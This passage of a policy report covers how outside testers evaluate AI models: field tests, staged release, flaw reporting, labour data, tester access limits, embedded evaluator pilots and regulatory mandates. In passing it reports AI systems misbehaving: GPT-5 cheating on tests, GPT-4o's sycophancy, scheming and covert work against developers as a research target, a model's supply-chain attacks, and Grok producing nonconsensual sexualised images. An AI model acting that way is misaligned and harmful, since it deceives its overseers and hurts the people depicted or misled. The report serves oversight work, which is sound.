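| Flaw and incident reports | Particular failures that somebody recognises | From the first report onward |
| Payroll records | Changes in employment by age and occupation | About two months |
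| Surveys linked to government records | Differences in pay and hours between users and non-users | About 15 months |

The American programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) was designed to include ordinary users. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of evaluation. Model testing checks whether an application can do what its maker claims, red-teaming stress-tests it, and field testing examines how people use it under normal conditions. Field tests can show what content users encountered, whether it had good or bad effects, how often those effects occurred and whom they affected. For example, a red-teamer might get a meal planner to recommend a dangerous diet after fifty attempts, while a field test could show that ordinary users never receive that advice but often misread the portion sizes.

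*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The three scenarios, TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder, match the film guide, meal planner and travel adviser in the public red-teaming exercise described earlier. Professional assessors labelled the conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) concluded that the three levels can produce both expert judgements and users' impressions, and that evaluators can combine them in a "measurement tree", which shows how each result contributes to an overall score. This conclusion about the method doesn't establish that the scores predict what happens after release.

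NIST describes the conditions of its field tests as "pseudo-real world", which is a serious limitation when testing for diffuse effects. Volunteers who try an AI travel adviser for an afternoon don't stop using human travel agents, so the tests can't show whether agencies would close. NIST says the programme might later expand to broader effects, including those on the workforce, if resources allow. It would then need methods that go well beyond sessions with individual users.

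Staged release means giving a model to some people before others. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months while it watched for misuse. A staged release could also provide the missing comparison group, but only if the developer chose the early users at random. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers chose when to start using AI, and the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues, so simply comparing the two groups would have mistaken that existing difference for an effect of AI. Anthropic's initial release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations gave defenders a head start but did not create a fair comparison.

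Even random selection wouldn't solve the problem if the groups compete. Suppose a law firm with early access wins ten clients from a firm without it. One firm gains ten and the other loses ten, so comparing them shows a gap of twenty, although the total number of clients hasn't changed. Researchers could reduce this problem by staging a release across distant cities instead of rival firms, but they would have fewer and less similar groups to compare.

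Developers can also study how people use a model without reading individual conversations. Anthropic's system Clio uses an AI model to summarise conversations, leaving out identifying details, and to group similar ones, so that analysts see only the patterns. The company's Economic Index applies this method to work, matching conversations to job tasks and recording whether the user handed the task to the model or worked on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the index to distinguish occupations where AI replaces tasks from those where it assists. A capability evaluation can't make this distinction, because a model that can write a report could either replace a junior analyst or help one. But the index covers only one company's users, and it doesn't show what they did next or what happened to people who don't use AI.

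As with medical devices, testers can use problems found through monitoring to improve later tests. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of AI-written code that works but that users often misunderstand and misapply. A test that only ran the code would miss this problem. Once monitoring revealed it, testers could also check whether people understand the code.

Longpre (2025) points out in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that reports from the public cover more languages, professions and situations than any test team could. He says people who find a flaw usually tell nobody, email one company or post it on social media. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Recipients rarely pass reports on, so someone who finds a flaw shared by several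 companies' models has to report it to each of them. The researchers' own system, also called FLARE-AI, can send one report to many recipients.

Better reporting forms would help get particular faults fixed faster, but they would help less with diffuse effects. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. A graduate who can't find a suitable vacancy has no such event to report, and may not know whether AI contributed.

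Labour statistics can capture such cases, though with gaps. American government surveys often don't record what researchers need, or include too few young workers in AI-exposed jobs to give precise results. The payroll records are more detailed, but they overrepresent large firms and AI-exposed occupations. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* adds that standard statistics can miss jobs created by new technologies, which could make losses easier to see than gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to advertise more jobs they have little intention of filling, so the number of advertisements could hold steady while hiring falls.

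### Forecasts and simulations before release

Forecasting these effects can still help because some useful steps are possible only before a release. Researchers who expect a model to affect junior accountants can start recording how many of them firms hire, what they pay them and what tasks they assign. If the researchers wait until the effect is visible, they can no longer collect that baseline, and the effect may also be much harder to remedy (Collingridge's dilemma).

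*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red-teamers focus too much on faults in models and should also question whole projects, starting before anything is built. It suggests simulating cases in which a product works technically but fails socially, and asking what new problems the product might create. This exercise can't estimate how many jobs will disappear, but it can identify which people to monitor for harm.

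Predictions of AI's effects on work appear to be more accurate about direction than size. Economists had argued since the 1990s that weak links in a chain of production limit the benefit of improving the other links. This theory correctly implied that gains in coding would lead to smaller gains in finished software, but Demirer and colleagues had to estimate how much smaller from data collected after release. Researchers also rated occupations' exposure to AI using lists of job tasks and no employment data, and young workers later fell behind in the occupations rated as highly exposed. The ratings did not indicate that older workers in those occupations would be largely unaffected. Some of the occupations were also in trouble before ChatGPT, so part of the ratings' success may be coincidence.

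Numerical forecasts vary widely. Yotzov and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will raise American productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years, and another that it will add 1.5 percentage points a year, which would compound to about 16% over the decade. The two estimates use different definitions of productivity, but that can't explain such a large gap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Payroll data to June 2026 show nothing on that scale, though most of the five years remain.

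*How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes a more cautious format, in which Anthropic set out what could happen to American jobs under three levels of disruption. Scenarios help governments prepare for several outcomes, but later results cannot show that they were wrong unless someone assigns them probabilities.

Yotzov and colleagues tried to improve on this by asking executives only about their own firms, which they know best, and combining the answers. Over three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees, asked the same questions, expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5%. The executives' forecasts leave out firms that don't yet exist and jobs that arise because people have more money to spend.

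Researchers can at least check these forecasts after their deadline, around the end of 2028. OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale when it recorded its predictions of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour before releasing the model. Before a release, a developer could also publish how much it expects junior hiring to change in named occupations, and by what date. The first forecasts would probably be poor, but researchers could use a series of them to judge how far to trust the next one.

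## What testers are given, and which harms they are asked to look for

Outside testers could have checked the GPT-4o update for sycophancy in a few days, but nobody asked them to. By contrast, no test before a release could have shown how many junior accountants firms would stop hiring.

Testers can detect many other harms only if the developer cooperates. Developers decide how long outsiders have with a model, which version they see, how much they can use it and what they may publish, and each decision can leave some kinds of harm undetected or unreported. Developers and governments also choose which harms invited testers look for.

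### Time and usage limits

Axios reported that by July 2026, some testers had only days with a new model, instead of the weeks they once had. Many also had to share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap.

A cap on requests makes rare failures harder to find. Suppose five teams equally share a limit of 1,000 requests an hour. In five days, each team can send 24,000 requests. If every test is a single question and none reveals a failure, the failure rate is below about 1 in 8,000 by the rule of three. But if each test is an agent task that takes 1,000 requests, the team gets only 24 runs, and the rate could be as high as 12% even if none fails. Three weeks would allow about 100 runs, which would lower that bound to 3%.

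A short window also rules out some kinds of test. AISI's automated tests alone can take two weeks, while the trial of laboratory work took eight weeks and the trial of emotional dependence took four. A team with five days can give a model hacking tasks, but it can't find out whether people come to depend on the model. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which left little time to build new scenarios that the model might not recognise as tests.

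### Which version, and with which safeguards

A finding applies most directly to the version of the model that testers used. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI gave outside testers of o3 both early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final release candidates.

Testing the final release candidate may be too late, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model only internally, and that many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR their most capable internal models, whether or not they planned to release them, and told it how they used and monitored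 AI.

Whether testers should have a model with its safeguards on or off depends on the harm they are looking for. To measure hacking ability, they need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, which closed developers rarely give to independent testers. To learn how a chatbot treats a person in crisis, they should test the finished product with its safeguards on.

### Seven chatbots on voting questions

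A dispute over a test of election information shows why the version matters. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, testers working for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

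Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test ran through its developer interface, which programmers use to build Claude into their own software. The non-profit said it got comparable results on Claude's website. If so, missing safeguards don't explain most of the errors. The developer interface is worth testing anyway, because people use products that other companies have built on it.

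Outsiders can test for this harm because the questions have correct answers and anyone can ask them without the developer's permission. But testers would have to repeat the questions before each election, not just ask them once before release, because polling places and deadlines change while a model is in use. They would also need other evidence to learn how many voters acted on a wrong answer.

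### The model's reasoning and internal workings

Testers with "black-box" access see only a model's inputs and outputs. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for adding "white-box" methods, in which testers look inside the model to learn why it behaved as it did.

Access to the raw chain of thought lies between black-box and white-box access. It helped METR catch GPT-5 cheating, but it can't reveal what a model doesn't write down, which is one reason to want white-box access as well.

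Few tests need all of this. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, which draws on published safety research and interviews with AI researchers, found that poor access often limits research, but that the access needed varies greatly by subject. The voting test needed only the access the public has, while a search for scheming needs much more.

Developers have some legitimate reasons to limit what they give testers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, notes that replicating a developer's tests exactly may require trade secrets, or technical infrastructure that the company can't share securely. Outsiders can review the company's documents instead, but these describe how a safeguard should work, and it may not work that way in practice.

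### Testers inside the company

One way around the security problem is to have testers work inside the company. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models).

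The terms are narrower than what was promised. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on the terms that Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quotes from Apollo Research in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks | Four months |
| Main question | Do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating? | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would anyone notice? |
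| Redactions | OpenAI can request them for non-public information | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits on publishing | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing learned from talking to staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She values conversations with employees because they "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that embedded testing has no standards yet, that testers can ask to speak to more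 people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

An outsider who could read the missing messages might have connected the warning signs that different OpenAI teams saw separately before the Hugging Face breach. That is less likely when outsiders see only selected models and transcripts.

Transluce cannot publish results about internal models. If it found that one tended to attack outside systems, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but not the public. Other developers would then not learn from Transluce that they should check their own models for this tendency.

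Some delay in publishing a flaw is reasonable because a published flaw is most dangerous while it still works. This supports a delay of weeks or months, but not permanent silence about a flaw the company has already fixed. In September, OpenAI set out principles for outside assessors that include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

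Both organisations are at least allowed to say publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce also plans to list what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Readers can use that list to tell whether Transluce looked for a problem and found nothing or lacked the access to look.

### What developers report and outsiders study

Access to a model does not help testers detect harms that nobody studies. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports published by developers at a model's release with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, to see who reports on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. The paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine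 Learning.

The researchers scored how detailed the reporting on each subject was, from 0 to 3. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 meant a vague mention, 2 meant a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers found outside studies by searching for work on each subject, so those studies nearly always contained something relevant, but a developer's report scored 0 for every subject it left out. The scores also measure how fully an evaluation was described, which is weak evidence of its quality. The study does establish that developers often publish little or nothing on these subjects.

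Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps. They have published detailed studies of bias because anyone with access to a chatbot can test it for bias. But only 15 of the developers' 186 reports (8%) covered the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators, and outsiders had hardly covered them either. Researchers can't find out what a developer's contractors pay their staff by prompting its model. They need the developer's records or the workers' own accounts.

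Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said their company considered bias to some extent but downplayed it in the current political climate. Another said companies don't report environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, got the most attention, partly because business customers fear embarrassment.

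Others gave practical reasons, such as a shortage of staff and the lack of good methods for measuring privacy or working conditions. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is. But developers don't always seem to lack the ability to measure harms. They reported environmental costs more fully before late 2023 than they have since, so they evidently knew how to measure them.

The study left out effects on society as a whole, such as job losses and inequality, because they depend on how people use a model. It also left out reports by invited testers such as AISI, METR and Apollo Research, because those reports covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. So the outsiders with the best access were working on severe dangers, while those who studied bias and unequal performance mostly had only public access.

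### How mandates choose the harms

Testers' instructions help explain this division. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Its embedded pilots focus on model misbehaviour and the safeguards against it.

The American government's framework is even narrower. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the version completed in August 2026 consists of cybersecurity assessments. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this leaves nobody outside with the role of catching errors.

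The European Union's list is longer. Developers can use the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; hacking; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over which of those to pursue.

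| Who sets the task | Harms named | Can a developer decline? |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2026 | Hacking | Yes |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Weapons, loss of control, hacking, manipulation | Yes, but it must then show in another way that it complies with the AI Act |
| OpenAI, for outside tests of GPT-5 | Autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory planning, hacking | Yes |
| OpenAI, for its embedded pilots | Misbehaviour by models, weak safeguards | Yes |

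None of the four lists names discrimination, emotional dependence or wrong answers about voting. Independent outsiders can still study these harms, but the omission means nobody has to give them time, data or unreleased models.

The EU code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for these risks, with two exceptions. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process, or if they search early and can't find suitable evaluators. The second exception could be important, because the Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

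Once a model is on the market, signatories must also give a number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chain of thought, and a version with minimal safeguards if one exists. Testers elsewhere have to negotiate for each of these. Because this access comes after release, it can help end a harm sooner but not prevent it.

### The Grok image scandal

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real people so they appeared in bikinis or underwear. Grok often complied and posted the pictures publicly. Most of the pictures showed women, and some showed children.

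Testing whether a model will make sexualised images of people without their consent requires a photograph of an adult who has agreed to the test and one sentence of instructions. Reuters reporters ran this test on Grok in January, after xAI had announced restrictions, using clothed photographs of themselves and one another. In the first round, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, even though the reporters had told it that the people pictured did not consent. Anyone with early access to the feature could have run the same test before its release.

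It is less clear what testing xAI did. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, partly to determine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them, as EU law requires of very large platforms. The investigation doesn't establish that X failed to do so, and a written risk assessment wouldn't prove that anyone had tested Grok with the obvious request.

xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU code, but the chapter's four named risks do not include sexualised images of real people. The American framework did not yet exist, and it would not have covered such images either.

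If xAI's staff didn't already know what Grok would do, they would have found out from a short test. If they knew and released the feature anyway, the failure was in their judgement, and another test would have changed nothing unless the testers could publish the result or a regulator could act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point about scheming, that outside testing may achieve little if its findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

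### Severe dangers or common ones

There are good reasons to concentrate on a few severe dangers. A biological attack could do far more harm than a wrong polling date, and nobody can undo it. Tests of hacking ability also give unusually clear results. Testers most need a developer's help with these subjects. The Frontier Model Forum adds that outsiders are particularly useful in specialised or classified fields, where a company may lack the data or expertise to test its own model.

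The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people" or protect companies more than the public, though it does not oppose outside assessment itself. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also notes that people disagree about which risks are most important and how they might arise. If so, a list of four risks reflects a political choice as well as a technical one. New York City's hiring law showed that a mandate aimed at everyday harms does not guarantee success, but when no mandate covers a harm, finding it depends on volunteers.

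Part of this disagreement is about money and access, where the two sides conflict less than they seem to. Model versions without safeguards, classified knowledge and weeks of specialists' time are scarce, and it makes sense to use most of them to test for weapons and loss of control. The tests that would have exposed Grok's edits or Claude's errors about voting need almost none of those resources. A first afternoon of testing for a neglected harm may also reveal more than another week of testing for hacking. The argument from severity therefore justifies dividing effort unequally, but not leaving out tests that need so few resources.

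The conflict is sharper for harms that are common but take many people and a lot of time to study. A trial of emotional dependence needs hundreds of volunteers and several weeks with an unreleased model, which leaves testers less time for other work. How much time testers should give it depends on how someone weighs a small chance of catastrophe against moderate harm to a great many people, and testers have no special authority to decide that.

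Governments may soon have to decide in law which harms AI auditors must examine. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

### The dispute over British access

A government can also restrict what another government's testers see. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

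The companies did not object, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), and Anthropic limited AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The Trump administration soon reversed its request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), so developers could again give AISI models before release. AISI has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off, which suggests that OpenAI is cooperating again. Those results don't show whether AISI had the model before the public did.

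The order of testing matters mainly because the two governments run different tests. The American framework measures hacking ability, while AISI also studies how models behave. If AISI has to wait until after a release, a finding like the one about GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks comes too late to delay the release or to change the model beforehand.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

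A tester can be independent of a developer in some ways but not others. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which address part of this problem.

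Testers who refuse payment still face the main source of pressure, which is their dependence on companies for access. Because companies give access voluntarily, the researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side". He sees short testing windows and limited access as consequences. A tester who expects to need access to the next model has a reason to soften a harsh conclusion about this one, or to avoid a question the company would dislike. Outsiders are much less likely to notice an omitted question than a softened conclusion, which they can spot if they see the data.

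Public money is one alternative. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the American government's tests. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they depend for funding on the government agencies that sponsor them rather than on AI companies. Some of those agencies would use the results.

Testers can also share assumptions without having financial ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it regard AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Such ties don't make a measurement wrong, and anyone can repeat a test to check it, but they could influence which tests people think of running. A government that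 relies on a few like-minded organisations may therefore miss the same harms each time.

The people who tested chatbots on voting needed nobody's approval to begin or to publish, but they had access only to what the public could use. Testers inside OpenAI see far more but need the company's consent at almost every step. A legal right of access could let testers see more without depending so much on the developer's consent. The EU code goes some way towards creating such a right, but the developer still appoints the evaluators who test its model before release.
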